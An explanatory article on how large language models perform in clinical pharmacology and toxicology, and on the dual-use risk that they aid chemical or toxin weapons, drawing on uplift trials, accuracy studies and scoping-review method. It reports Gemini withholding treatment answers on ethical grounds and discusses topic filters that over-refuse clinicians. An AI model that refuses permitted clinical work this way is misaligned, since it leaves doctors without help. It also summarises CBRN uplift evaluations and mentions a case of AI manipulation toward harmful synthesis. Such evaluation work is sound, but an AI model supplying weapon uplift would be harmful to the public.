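# Large language models in clinical pharmacology and the risk of bioweapon-relevant knowledge

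## Why knowledge about medicines and poisons can also serve weapons

Clinical pharmacology is the study of how medicines act in people and how to use them safely. Toxicology is the study of how substances harm the body and how to prevent and treat poisoning. The two fields overlap heavily because almost any medicine becomes a poison at a high enough dose. Doctors, pharmacists and patients now ask large language models (LLMs) questions from both fields. LLMs are AI systems, such as ChatGPT, that are trained on text and can answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language.

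LLMs work differently from older medical software. *Safety Monitoring of High-Risk Antibiotics Using Artificial Intelligence*, a review of AI in drug safety, contrasts them with systems that learn from clinical data to predict a defined outcome. An LLM learns from vast amounts of general text to produce plausible language, and it sometimes invents drug interactions or references. That text includes much of what people have written about drugs and poisons. A model that can explain to a nurse why two medicines are dangerous together can give the same explanation to someone who wants to cause harm, and the gravest concern is a weapon that could kill many people. Most of the direct evidence on this risk comes from virology and general biology, so each finding needs checking before it is applied to medicines and poisons.

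### Dose, benefit and harm

Pharmacologists describe a drug by its dose-response curve, which plots the dose against the share of people who show a given effect. The curve is usually S-shaped: few people respond at low doses, the share then climbs steeply, and it levels off once nearly everyone responds. A drug has one such curve for the effect the doctor wants and another for each kind of harm. The median effective dose produces the wanted effect in half of people. The median toxic dose produces a particular harm in half of them. Dividing one by the other gives the therapeutic index:

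therapeutic index = median toxic dose ÷ median effective dose

Suppose that 10 units of a painkiller relieve pain in half of patients, and that 100 units dangerously slow the breathing of half. Its therapeutic index is 100 ÷ 10, or 10. A second painkiller works at the same dose but causes the same harm at 20 units, so its index is only 2. If a patient's kidneys clear either drug at half the normal speed, repeated doses build up to about twice the usual level in the blood, and 10 units act roughly like 20. That is still far below the median toxic dose of the first drug but equal to that of the second, which a doctor could not foresee from the effective dose alone.

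The index is also crude, because it compares two midpoints and ignores how widely people differ. If the second drug's curves are shallow, a dose too small to help some patients will already poison others. Prescribers therefore also need to know which organ fails first, who is most vulnerable, which combinations are dangerous, how soon signs of harm appear and what reverses them. Removing that knowledge from a medical reference, or from an LLM that clinicians use as one, would make prescribing less safe.

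The same knowledge can guide someone choosing a weapon, and governments have used it that way. *Lost in the Gap* (Crowley and Dando, 2023) describes state research on chemicals that act on the central nervous system, some of them pharmaceuticals, as supposedly non-lethal weapons. Many of these chemicals have low safety margins. A doctor giving a sedating drug adjusts the dose to each patient and watches for trouble, but no one could do that for a crowd. In 2002 Russian security forces released such a chemical as an aerosol in a Moscow theatre where attackers held more than 900 hostages, and it killed more than 120 of them.

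Knowledge and tools that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends are usually called dual-use. Crowley and Dando include pharmacology, medicinal chemistry and toxicology among the fields whose advances are dual-use. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues note in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025) that researchers have explored designing more toxic molecules by computer.

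### Chemical agents, toxins and infectious agents

A chemical agent injures through its chemical action on the body. A toxin also acts chemically, but it is a poison made by a living organism. *The Biological Weapons Convention* (Goldblat, 1997) distinguishes toxins from biological agents using a 1970 report by the World Health Organization. Biological agents, such as viruses and bacteria, depend for their effects on multiplying in the target organism, while toxins are lifeless and cannot reproduce.

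| | Chemical agent | Toxin | Infectious agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies in the body | No | No | Yes |
| Causes contagious disease | No | No | Some do |
| Main weapons treaty | Chemical Weapons Convention | Both conventions | Biological Weapons Convention |

Toxins fall under two treaties partly because biological and chemical weapons were negotiated separately. By Goldblat's account, diplomats had long wanted to ban both together, but by the late 1960s a joint ban was out of reach. The United Kingdom and a few other Western countries proposed dealing with biological weapons first, and the socialist states and many non-aligned ones eventually agreed. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs page *Biological Weapons Convention* lists 189 member states. The treaty covers toxins ["whatever their origin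 or method of production"](#), so it applies to synthetic copies as well as natural toxins. Because toxins are chemicals, Goldblat regards their inclusion as a step towards the later ban on chemical weapons.

The Chemical Weapons Convention followed in 1993. The treaty text published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) defines a toxic chemical as one whose chemical action on life processes can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm, regardless of its origin. Toxins therefore qualify without being named, although the treaty does name two in its lists of chemicals for verification.

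The chemical and biological weapons conventions restrict substances according to their purpose rather than banning them outright. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as medical or pharmaceutical work, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention has a similar exemption for "prophylactic" purposes, which its negotiators took to include diagnosis, therapy and immunisation. However, Goldblat points out that its members never agreed how much of an agent each purpose justifies.

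A dispute over Syria shows how hard it can be to judge the purpose of toxin production. In 2014 Syria declared a toxin production site to the OPCW as a chemical weapons production facility, yet said that the toxin had been for medical purposes such as cancer research and treatment. Crowley and Dando find the two statements hard to reconcile and consider the matter open. They also argue that covering toxins under two treaties works badly in practice, because officials responsible for one treaty can leave the problem to those responsible for the other. An AI developer deciding which questions about toxins a model should answer must also judge purpose, usually with far less information than a weapons inspector has.

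*Toxins as weapons of mass destruction*, a medical review, accepts that grouping toxins with biological agents suits treaties and research administration, but recommends that clinicians assess casualties with toxins' chemical behaviour in mind. The distinction between toxins and other biological agents also affects how experts rank the dangers of AI. Pannu and colleagues want safety tests to begin with capabilities that could lead to pandemics, because they consider toxins and non-transmissible pathogens self-limited, though able to harm large groups. That ranking helps explain why much more of the evidence concerns viruses than poisons.

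### The loose use of "bioweapon"

Medical papers on AI often don't separate biological from chemical weapons. The subtitle of *Artificial intelligence in clinical pharmacology* (Rubinic, Kurtov and colleagues, 2023) includes "bioweapon potential", but the abstract describes a case study of AI manipulation leading to "harmful substance synthesis", a phrase that fits a chemical at least as well as a germ. Watari and Tokuda (2023) replied in *Letter to the editor concerning the article* with the example of Unit 731, the Japanese army unit that developed biological weapons, taking "bioweapon" in its historical military sense. *Large Language Models and Biorisk* (2023), published in a bioethics journal, uses "bioagents" for both pathogens and chemical weapons.

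The overlap in the treaties may have encouraged this usage, and people in medicine readily attach the prefix "bio" to anything that acts on a living body. The usage makes results easy to misread, because evidence that a model helps people grow a virus is only weak evidence of whether it helps them make a poison. Even studies with explicit definitions need careful reading. For example, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) places toxins in the biological category of CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons).

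### From knowledge to capability

To use a substance as a weapon, a person who knows it is harmful would still have to obtain it or its ingredients, produce enough of it, put it into a usable form and deliver it, all without being poisoned or caught. Gupta and colleagues had specialists score such stages separately. Clinical toxicology mostly concerns recognising poisoning, predicting its severity and treating it after exposure. That knowledge may help someone choose a substance, but it helps much less with making or delivering one. LLMs complicate this distinction because a single system can answer questions about medicine, chemistry and logistics in one conversation.

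Following a correct answer also takes skill. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) argue that for untrained people, skill is often a bigger barrier in biology than knowledge. They distinguish help with describing a procedure from "real uplift", which enables someone to carry it out competently. Part of the difference is tacit knowledge, practical skill learned by doing, though according to an analysis cited in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), this barrier is overstated.

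According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report finds that AI systems can produce laboratory instructions and help troubleshoot experiments, but that practical barriers leave substantial uncertainty about the added real-world risk. Those barriers may not be equally high for every kind of weapon. Romero-Severson and colleagues studied work with bacteria, whereas handling hazardous chemicals requires different skills and equipment.

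### What uplift means

Uplift is how much better a person does with a model than with the internet and other existing resources alone. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI safety tests, describes the basic study design, in which people attempt a difficult task with and without AI assistance and researchers compare the results.

Suppose 100 people attempt a harmless laboratory task with internet access, and 20 succeed. Another 100 people have internet access and a model, and 30 succeed. The model has raised the success rate by 10 percentage points. The risk ratio, which is the success rate with the model divided by the rate without it, is 30 ÷ 20, or 1.5. Both figures matter because a rise from 1 success in 100 to 3 in 100 triples the rate but adds only two successes. If 30 people succeed in each group, the study has found no uplift, even if the model's answers look alarming.

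A worrying answer from a language model is a reason to investigate, but it does not by itself show that the model increases the risk of weapons development. The information may already be easy to find. It may be wrong in a way that a specialist would notice but a beginner would not, since language models can invent drug interactions. Or it may be correct but still leave the user unable to complete a later step. Comparing the answer with existing resources is especially important in pharmacology, where warnings about overdose and interactions are public because patients need them.

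Gupta and colleagues asked 527 people with limited scientific training to write plans for a simulated attack, some using an internet search engine and others using an unreleased AI model. Specialists then scored the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model. The study counted an improvement as "material" uplift only if it was statistically significant and spanned at least 10% of the scoring scale, both when people wrote new plans and when they revised old ones. It found material uplift only in the radiological category. The chemical category showed none, although 69% of the ratings put the model's instruction at expert level or above. The biological category, which includes toxins, also showed none, with 19% of ratings at expert level.

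This is good evidence that a model can give impressive instruction without providing uplift, but weaker evidence that this model was harmless. The threshold was demanding, and one improvement in the non-scientific parts of revised chemical plans came close to it. Each scenario also specified the harmful agent in advance, so the result may not hold for other substances. Nobody carried out the plans, so the scores record what specialists expected to happen.

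Such studies are difficult to compare because organisations use the word "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that the research organisation RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute ties it to harmful tasks and bad actors. OpenAI has used it for improvements between versions of a model, with no human user involved. The paper also distinguishes benchmarks, which score models on fixed sets of questions or tasks, from trials that randomly assign people to work with or without AI. Benchmarks can show what a model knows, but measuring uplift as defined here requires a comparison between people.

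How much a model helps also depends on who is using it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the replies. If the same holds for drugs and poisons, a pharmacy student might gain more from a model than a layperson, and a trial that recruited only laypeople would miss the difference.

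## What language models do in clinical pharmacology, and how well

How much a model helps someone depends partly on how often its answers are right. There is plenty of evidence on this for medicines, because doctors and pharmacists began testing chatbots on their own work soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Their studies cover five main uses.

| Use | What goes in | What comes out | Who checks it |
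|---|---|---|---|
| Drug information | A question, often with the patient's age, illness and current medicines | A written answer | A pharmacist or physician; at home, often nobody |
| Interaction checks | A list of medicines, sometimes with symptoms | A suspected interaction and a change of treatment | The prescriber or a pharmacist |
| Prescribing-error detection | A prescription and the patient's notes | A list of problems with suggested corrections | A pharmacist, who can overrule it |
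| Adverse-event monitoring | Clinical notes and discharge summaries | The drug, the reaction, its timing and its severity | A clinician or drug-safety reviewer |
| Poisoning advice | Symptoms, vital signs and an account of the exposure | A likely substance, treatment advice or a draft record | An emergency doctor or toxicologist; at home, often nobody |

### Drug information

At the drug information centre of Hannover Medical School, physicians and pharmacists draft answers to drug questions, and a senior physician must authorise each one. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) put 70 consecutive questions that the centre had received in 2023 to ChatGPT 3.5. Three doctors compared the chatbot's answers with the centre's without knowing which was which. All three rated the centre's answers higher and found factual errors more often in the chatbot's.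 OpenAI has replaced that model several times since, so the result is now mostly of historical interest.

*Evaluation of the Accuracy and Reliability of Responses Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (Ordak, Adamczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-3.5, Gemini Advanced 2.0 and DeepSeek V2.5 in May 2025. Newer versions have replaced all four. The comparison used 20 published cases of successful drug treatment, 20 of drug interactions, and 240 questions from the Polish specialist examination for hospital pharmacists. Specialists scored the case answers from 0 to 10, mainly on how closely they matched the published account.

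The models all answered between 83% and 86% of the examination questions correctly, but their results on the cases differed more. ChatGPT-4o generally did best and Gemini worst. On the more detailed treatment questions, Gemini averaged 5.3, while both versions of ChatGPT averaged just over 7. These scores probably understate how often the advice was acceptable, because a model that recommended a standard treatment lost marks if the patient's own doctors had chosen a different one. Gemini also scored low partly because it often withheld specific answers on ethical grounds, such as the risk of someone following a treatment without consulting a physician.

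Huang, Sun and Liu (2026), in *A comparative study of the performance of different large language models*, tested newer models on 480 questions from the 2024 Chinese pharmacist licensing examination. In April 2026 they gave each question once to Kimi 2.6, Doubao 2.0, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and ChatGPT 5.4. Kimi and ChatGPT, at least, now have newer versions. All five models scored above the 60% pass mark, from 72.5% for ChatGPT to 89.6% for Kimi. On average they did best on the clinical use of drugs (89.5%) and worst on pharmacy regulation (76.5%), where the rules change often and differ between countries. They averaged only 69% on the 40 questions with more than one correct option, where a partly correct answer scored nothing.

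*Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging*, a 2026 review, reports that most evaluations of health-care LLMs still measure accuracy or examination performance rather than effects on care. Examination scores are easy to collect, but an examination question supplies the relevant facts and usually a short list of possible answers, while a pharmacist looking at a real prescription has to notice that something is wrong.

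### Interactions and prescribing errors

One of Ordak and colleagues' cases shows how hard a drug interaction can be to notice. A child with pneumonia took a steroid syrup containing alcohol, then received an antibiotic that reacts with alcohol, and his face flushed. ChatGPT-3.5 attributed the symptoms mainly to the infection and suggested an antibiotic allergy as a second possibility. The child's first doctors had also diagnosed an allergy. *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging*, drawing on a scoping review of medication safety, describes a similar but broader pattern in which models do well on common interactions but fail on rare ones and on guidelines newer than their training data.

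Huang, Sun and Liu tested this skill directly in *Performance of large language models in prescription review* (2026). They took 100 prescriptions from a national pharmacy competition, in which experts had identified 270 problems, and asked the same five chatbot products to find all the problems. The table shows these results beside the examination scores.

| Chatbot | Examination questions correct | Prescription problems found |
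|---|---|---|
| Kimi | 89.6% | 70.4% |
| Doubao | 89.0% | 52.2% |
| DeepSeek | 87.3% | 64.8% |
| Qwen | 77.9% | 56.7% |
| ChatGPT | 72.5% | 45.2% |

Every chatbot did worse on the prescriptions than on the examination, and Doubao, which had nearly matched Kimi on the examination, fell well behind it. Detection of the 33 drug interactions ranged from 30% for ChatGPT and Doubao to 73% for Qwen. The researchers didn't count false alarms in the main score, so unnecessary warnings didn't lower it. The ChatGPT results need particular caution because the team ran both tests through public websites in the same week, yet the examination paper lists the version as ChatGPT 5.4 and the prescription paper lists it as gpt-4o-mini, a much older and smaller model.

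In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) studied pharmacists working with a model. They built 91 prescribing errors into 40 fictional but realistic cases from 16 medical and surgical specialties. They first tested Gemini Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all since superseded. Claude did best, correctly identifying 51% of the errors. Six pharmacists in Singapore then reviewed some cases alone and others with Claude's output attached.

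Pharmacists reached 46% accuracy alone and 61% with the model. A test comparing pharmacist, model and both together found no significant difference (p = 0.38), which is unsurprising with only six participants. The model alone caught 52% of errors that could cause serious harm, and pharmacists working with it caught 66%. On dosing errors, though, accuracy fell from 52% without the model to 43% with it. Ong and colleagues point out that dosing rules vary between hospitals and regions, and that Claude's general training data may not have matched local practice. The model may therefore have misled pharmacists by stating wrong doses confidently.

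Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, cite Ong's study as showing a significant improvement, but Ong's overall result does not support that. Their own results are much stronger. They ran Qwen3-14B on a hospital's internal server, so patient data stayed inside the hospital. Qwen3-14B is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and its developer cannot control later use. Two junior pharmacists reviewed the same 213 real outpatient prescriptions, and for each prescription one worked unaided and the other used the model. Accuracy was 82.6% without the model and 97.2% with it. The pharmacists caught 34 of the 62 faulty prescriptions unaided and 61 with help, in about half the time.

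The difference between the two studies probably comes more from the task than from the model. Liu's prescriptions typically contained two drugs, and most of the faults were drugs that did not suit the recorded diagnosis, which the model could check against the official package insert. Ong's cases typically involved 13 medication orders for patients with several illnesses. Liu's sample also contained no clinically significant drug interactions, so the study did not test whether the system can find them.

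### Adverse-event monitoring

Doctors often describe a drug reaction in their notes long before anyone records it in a database. LLMs can search those notes for a drug, a reaction and signs that the drug caused the reaction. *Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events* (Zitu, Owen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 39 articles on the subject. Many of the systems it covers are small models trained for this task rather than general chatbots.

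One system used GPT-4o to look for immune reactions to cancer treatment in three groups of patients. It found 74–88% of true cases and correctly cleared 85–94% of patients without a reaction, but it still tended to report too many reactions. This happens because even a low error rate produces many false alerts when most patients have no reaction. If 50 of 1,000 patients have a reaction, a model that finds 80% of them and correctly clears 90% of everyone else will flag 40 real cases and 95 false ones, so fewer than a third of its alerts will be right. A reviewer can still save time by reading 135 records instead of 1,000, if missing 10 real cases is acceptable.

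The benefit to patients is less clear. Zitu and colleagues knew of no prospective trial of how well the tools for immune reactions perform. *Safety Monitoring of High-Risk Antibiotics Using Artificial Intelligence* reaches a similar conclusion for antibiotics and recommends that clinical pharmacologists lead the testing and oversight of such tools.

### Poisoning

Clinical toxicology has fewer studies, but several from 2026 tested recent models. *Comparative Accuracy of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Complex Toxic Exposures* (Brown, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 25 written cases of rare or complicated poisoning. The models diagnosed 88% to 96% of cases correctly, but some made unsupported treatment recommendations or gave specific doses and antidote details that needed checking.

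Real patients are harder to diagnose because they may be unconscious or unwilling to say what they took. *Learning Diagnostic Reasoning for Decision Support in Toxicology* (Oberländer, Bani-Harouni and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 870 mixed overdoses from a Munich hospital, where laboratory tests had later confirmed the substances. The models received vital signs, symptoms and free-text notes, and had to identify which of 14 drug classes were present. On a score that penalises both missed and wrongly named substances, six models not tuned for the task scored between 48% and 53%. Two conventional programs that used no free text scored 56% and 58%. A small model that the team trained specifically for the task scored 64%.

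On 25 of the cases, the tuned model identified 62% of the substances present and a hospital toxicologist identified 36%. The model also named absent substances more often. In 15 instances it named one that the toxicologist had correctly ruled out, and the reverse happened six times. One expert and 25 cases are too few to establish whether models or toxicologists perform better. The study is better evidence that general models can struggle with the incomplete information that emergency doctors have.

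Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, tested how well language models write medical records, rather than how well they diagnose from scratch. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp used earlier notes to write the senior doctor's first ward-round record for 256 poisoned patients. Emergency physicians who did not know who had written each record scored DeepSeek's at 24.1 out of 25, the hospital doctors' at 23.9 and GPT-5.1's at 23.3. In the 31 cases involving natural toxins, DeepSeek and the doctors scored about the same, and GPT-5.1 scored lower.

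The models' records scored well for quality but had some important faults. The models averaged more than two errors per record, compared with 1.4 for the doctors, mostly because they left out relevant findings. Fabrications were about equally common in all three groups, and one doctor's record listed blood-pressure drugs that the patient never received. Reviewers judged eight DeepSeek records, five GPT-5.1 records and two doctors' records capable of causing permanent harm or worse. The paper reports that difference as significant, but a standard chi-square test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.16, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

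### Fabricated facts

A nurse can spot a misspelt drug name, but an invented dose in a fluent sentence looks just like a real one, and the people most likely to rely on it are the least able to check it. Liu and colleagues found that, without reference material, their model contradicted the package insert or clinical guidance in 42 of 213 prescriptions. Supplying the relevant insert reduced that to 10. Huang, Sun and Liu also report that models invented drug names, doses and side effects during the licensing examination, but they give no count, and they had told the models to answer with option letters only.

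Whether an error is dangerous or overcautious matters as much as how often errors occur. *Safety in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested ChatGPT's and Gemini's advice on how long before regional anaesthesia patients should stop taking blood thinners, where stopping too late can cause serious complications. The models agreed with the guidelines at almost the same rate, 64% for ChatGPT and 62% for Gemini, but their errors differed. ChatGPT recommended too short a gap in 20% of evaluations and gave no specific time in another 16%. Gemini's advice was dangerous in 12% and overcautious in 22%.

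Some patients have already come to harm after following a chatbot's advice. UVA Health describes a 60-year-old man who developed bromide poisoning after replacing his table salt with a toxic substitute, and a 19-year-old who died after ChatGPT reassured him about combining a plant-based drug with a sedative. Newer models still make serious mistakes, at least in neighbouring fields. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) reports major factual errors in 2.7% of ChatGPT-5.5's answers to patients' questions about lung disease, 5.3% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's and 7.3% of Grok 4.1's.

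The same unreliability would hamper someone trying to misuse a model. Suppose a plan depends on five answers, each with a 90% chance of being right. If the errors are independent and the user catches none of them, the chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. At 98% accuracy per answer, it rises to about 90%, so this obstacle shrinks quickly as models improve.

Model errors provide little protection against misuse. A user with some training may notice a mistake and correct it, and even a failed attempt can injure bystanders or the person making it. A person planning harm may also need only a few correct answers, while a hospital needs nearly every answer to be right across thousands of patients. An error rate that makes a model unfit for unsupervised prescribing therefore does not show that the model is safe to release.

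### An ordinary question about an overdose

A doctor in a small hospital might ask a model how to treat an adult who has swallowed an unknown number of opioid painkillers and is now drowsy and breathing slowly. The urgent steps are to support the patient's breathing and give the antidote. The doctor also needs to know that the antidote can wear off before the opioid does, particularly with slow-release tablets, so a patient who wakes up and seems well may later stop breathing. This risk determines how long to observe the patient.

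A good answer would also include a question about what else the patient took. The Munich patients had an average of 2.7 of the tested substance classes in their bodies, and some painkiller tablets contain a second drug that damages the liver after a delay. Craig Smollin, a medical director at the California Poison Control System, told Lassen News that the risk depends on age, weight, dose, timing and the exact product. The expert guidance in *Management of pharmaceutical and recreational drug poisoning* suggests consulting a poison centre for severe or complicated cases, but it found no conclusive evidence that this improves outcomes. To decide whether a patient with no symptoms can safely go home, the doctor may also need to know roughly how much of the drug is dangerous.

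Only that last item overlaps much with what a poisoner would want, and the rest is about treatment. A filter that works by topic can't make this distinction. It would detect a powerful sedating drug, a question about toxic amounts and a person who has nearly stopped breathing, which also describe the drug-based incapacitating weapons some governments have studied. Blocking the question would be an over-refusal, the refusal of a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one.

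In *ChatGPT in Clinical Toxicology*, Abdel-Messih and Kamel Boulos (2023) found that an early ChatGPT answered their questions about a typical case of organophosphate poisoning well. Organophosphates include both common farm pesticides and nerve agents, and the treatments for exposure to them overlap. A filter aimed at chemical weapons could therefore easily stop a doctor from getting help for a poisoned farmworker.

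Referring the user to a human expert is sometimes the better response. Rutgers' *Even AI Knows Its Limits* describes a pregnant woman who took her husband's antidepressant by mistake and asked an AI platform what to do. The platform told her to call the poison line, where specialists assessed the medicine and her stage of pregnancy. The referral was good advice for her, but it would not help a poison line specialist who consulted a model.

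## The scoping-review method and the 2023 review of bioweapon risk

The 2023 paper in which Rubinic and colleagues connected clinical pharmacology with bioweapons combined a case study with a scoping review. A scoping review is a structured literature search that maps what researchers have studied, usually without pooling the results or grading their quality. Unlike tests of individual chatbots, it can reveal that a field has neglected a subject, but it doesn't measure how dangerous that subject is.

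### How a scoping review works

In *Scoping studies*, Arksey and O'Malley (2005) divided a scoping review into five stages and illustrated them with their own review of services for people who care for someone with a mental health problem.

Reviewers begin by choosing a question and defining its terms. Arksey and O'Malley, for example, had to decide whether day care for a patient counts as a service for the carer. They recommend starting broad and narrowing once the size of the literature is clear. Defining terms would be harder for a team reviewing LLMs and bioweapons. A search for "biological weapon" alone would miss papers about toxic chemicals, while adding "toxicity" would return many papers on drug side effects.

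Arksey and O'Malley next searched 16 databases, checked the reference lists of the papers they found, went through key journals by hand and contacted relevant organisations. They found 3,867 references. Two of the databases returned more than 1,500 references each and four returned fewer than ten, so a team that picks the wrong databases can miss most of the literature.

In the third stage, screening, reviewers apply rules for keeping or rejecting each reference, first to its title and abstract and then to the full article. Arksey and O'Malley obtained about 480 full articles and kept 204. They then "charted" each one by recording its authors, location, study population, method and results in a standard form. The last stage is the summary, usually a set of counts and a description of the main themes.

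Arksey and O'Malley also suggest an optional consultation with people who have first-hand knowledge of the subject. In their own review, published studies mostly measured carers' stress, burden or knowledge. The people they consulted also cared about benefits to the patient, the family and society, which they would not have learned from the literature search alone.

A team normally writes a protocol in advance, which states the question, the places to search and the rules for inclusion. Arksey and O'Malley settled their inclusion rules only after becoming familiar with the literature. That flexibility helps in an unfamiliar field, but it also lets reviewers adjust the rules until the results suit them. Many teams now register the protocol publicly before they begin, so readers can spot later changes. Others have also refined the stages. JBI's *10.1.3 The scoping review framework*, part of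 a widely used manual for reviewers, presents the original version alongside two rounds of improvements.

In *PRISMA Extension for Scoping Reviews (PRISMA-ScR)* (2018), Tricco, Lillie and colleagues published a checklist for reporting scoping reviews. PRISMA stands for Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic reviews and Meta-Analyses. The checklist requires reviewers to publish the complete search for at least one database so that others can repeat it. They must also give the number of records at each stage, with reasons for exclusions, and name their funders. The checklist has 20 essential items and two optional ones. Both optional items concern critical appraisal, so a review can meet the standard in full without assessing the quality of the studies it includes.

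The main difference between the two methods is that a scoping review maps what has been written on a topic, while a systematic review tries to answer a narrow question from all the relevant evidence. Reviewers could use a scoping review to find out what researchers have written about LLMs and chemical weapons. To find out whether people with an LLM complete a harmless chemistry task more often than people with only the internet, they would need a systematic review. They would decide in advance which study designs to accept, assess each study for bias and, if the studies were similar enough, combine their results into one estimate.

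*Systematic review or scoping review?* (Munn, Peters and colleagues, 2018) recommends a scoping review for finding gaps in knowledge, clarifying concepts or examining how researchers have studied a topic. It was therefore a reasonable choice for bioweapon risk in 2023, when chatbots were new and medical authors used the word "bioweapon" loosely. However, Arksey and O'Malley warn that a scoping review may miss gaps in knowledge where studies exist but are poor.

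### What counts of papers measure

*The Risks to Patients Associated with Using Artificial Intelligence Tools in Pharmacy* (Zhang, Le and colleagues, 2026) shows both the value of the scoping-review method and how easily readers can misinterpret its numbers. Zhang, Le and colleagues searched four databases on 20 March 2025. They screened for risk but left it out of the search terms, so they could see how much of the literature on AI in pharmacy practice mentioned it.

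| Stage | Papers |
|---|---|
| Found, after software removed duplicates | 11,984 |
| Rejected on title and abstract | 9,712 |
| Further duplicates removed by hand | 539 |
| Examined in full | 1,733 |
| Discussed any risk to patients | 265 |
| Gave risk at least a paragraph of its own | 84 |
| Gave risk at least half of the paper | 18 |

Two people screened each paper independently. They agreed on 95% of titles and abstracts, but since they rejected most papers, they would often have agreed by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

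kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The team reports a kappa of 0.80. With 95% observed agreement, this implies that the reviewers would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance, because (0.95 − 0.75) ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 0.80. They achieved about four-fifths of the possible agreement beyond chance. This is a good result, so inconsistent screening probably explains little of what they found.

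Of the 1,733 papers, 265 (15%) discussed risk to patients and 84 (5%) gave it at least a paragraph. These percentages slightly understate the attention paid to risk. Zhang and colleagues dropped 595 of the papers because they were not about pharmacy practice or AI, were not in English or could not be obtained, and some of those may have discussed risk. Among the other 1,138, 23% discussed risk to patients and 7% gave it at least a paragraph. Either way, most authors who wrote about AI in pharmacy did not mention that it might harm a patient.

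The review counts papers, so its percentages describe what authors chose to write about, not how often AI harms patients. Estimating the rate of harm would require counting the patients who used an AI tool and how many of them came to harm. If every pharmacy journal began requiring a paragraph on risk, the 15% would rise towards 100% even if the tools and patient outcomes stayed the same.

The number of papers on each type of risk likewise doesn't measure how dangerous that risk is. Inaccurate output appeared in 196 of the papers, privacy and data security in 121, and bias in 120. Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user, appeared in only one, though it could lead a pharmacist to trust a wrong dose. Zhang and colleagues were surprised to find nothing on alert fatigue (ignoring warnings because they are frequent) or automation bias (accepting a computer's suggestion without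 thinking). Both are known problems with older hospital software.

The papers discussed possible harms rather than actual injuries to patients. This doesn't show that no one was injured, because some people harmed after following a chatbot's advice had no pharmacist or researcher involved. Zhang and colleagues don't list misuse for weapons among the risks, but little can be concluded from this either, because their inclusion rules covered only harm to people seeking or receiving care. They would have included a paper about a poisoner using a chatbot only if its author had described the victim as a patient.

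Two other reviews of medicines and AI included far fewer papers. Liu, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *A Scoping Review on Generative AI and Large Language Models*, looked for studies of whether generative AI can reduce harm from medication. Al-Arkee, Falade and Paudyal (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Medicines Information*, looked for studies of AI as a source of information about medicines.

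| Review | Latest date covered | Records found | Kept | Searched outside journals | Graded study quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | March 2025 | 11,984 | 265 papers, 7 reports | Yes, seven pharmacy organisations | None reported |
| Liu, Ong and colleagues | February 2024 | 2,203 | 14 | No | No |
| Al-Arkee and colleagues | January 2025 | 1,911 | 14 | No | No formal grading |

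Liu, Ong and colleagues kept 14 of 2,203 records, or 0.6%, but the gap between this figure and the 15% in the pharmacy review doesn't show that their subject is much more neglected. The 2,203 records were raw search results, whereas the 1,733 papers in the pharmacy review had already passed a first screening. A fairer comparison starts with the records left after removing duplicates, of which Liu, Ong and colleagues kept 0.8% and Zhang and colleagues kept about 2%. Even this comparison is rough, because one team wanted studies that developed or applied a tool and the other accepted a single sentence about risk.

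None of the 14 studies that Liu, Ong and colleagues found had tested a model prospectively, on new cases as they arose in practice, and none reported what happened to patients. The reviewers could therefore say that the tools looked promising for tasks such as detecting drug interactions, but not that they made patients safer. The scoping-review method worked as intended here because it exposed a specific gap that new studies could fill.

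### The 2023 review of bioweapon risk

Rubinic and colleagues published their paper in the *British Journal of Clinical Pharmacology*, online in September 2023 and in print in March 2024. The six authors came from hospitals and universities in Croatia and London, and included an engineer and two doctors working in clinical toxicology. They searched PubMed, Scopus and the Web of Science Core Collection for articles on the misuse of AI and LLMs to create bioweapons. All three databases consist mainly of published academic work, with PubMed covering medicine and biology and the other two covering the sciences more broadly.

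The abstract mentions a specific search protocol but gives no search terms, cut-off date or screening counts. Readers cannot tell from the abstract alone how many papers the review covers, or how many of them reported an experiment rather than an opinion. The main conclusion, that AI and LLMs are vulnerable to dual use, is believable but does not indicate how likely or how serious the misuse would be.

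Rubinic and colleagues looked for regulations on OECD.ai, a website where the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development collects information about countries' AI policies. They concluded that existing regulations did not adequately address the ethical concerns. OECD.ai was a sensible source because medical databases seldom index regulations, but it shows what governments have written down rather than what they enforce. Governments have also adopted more rules since the 2023 review.

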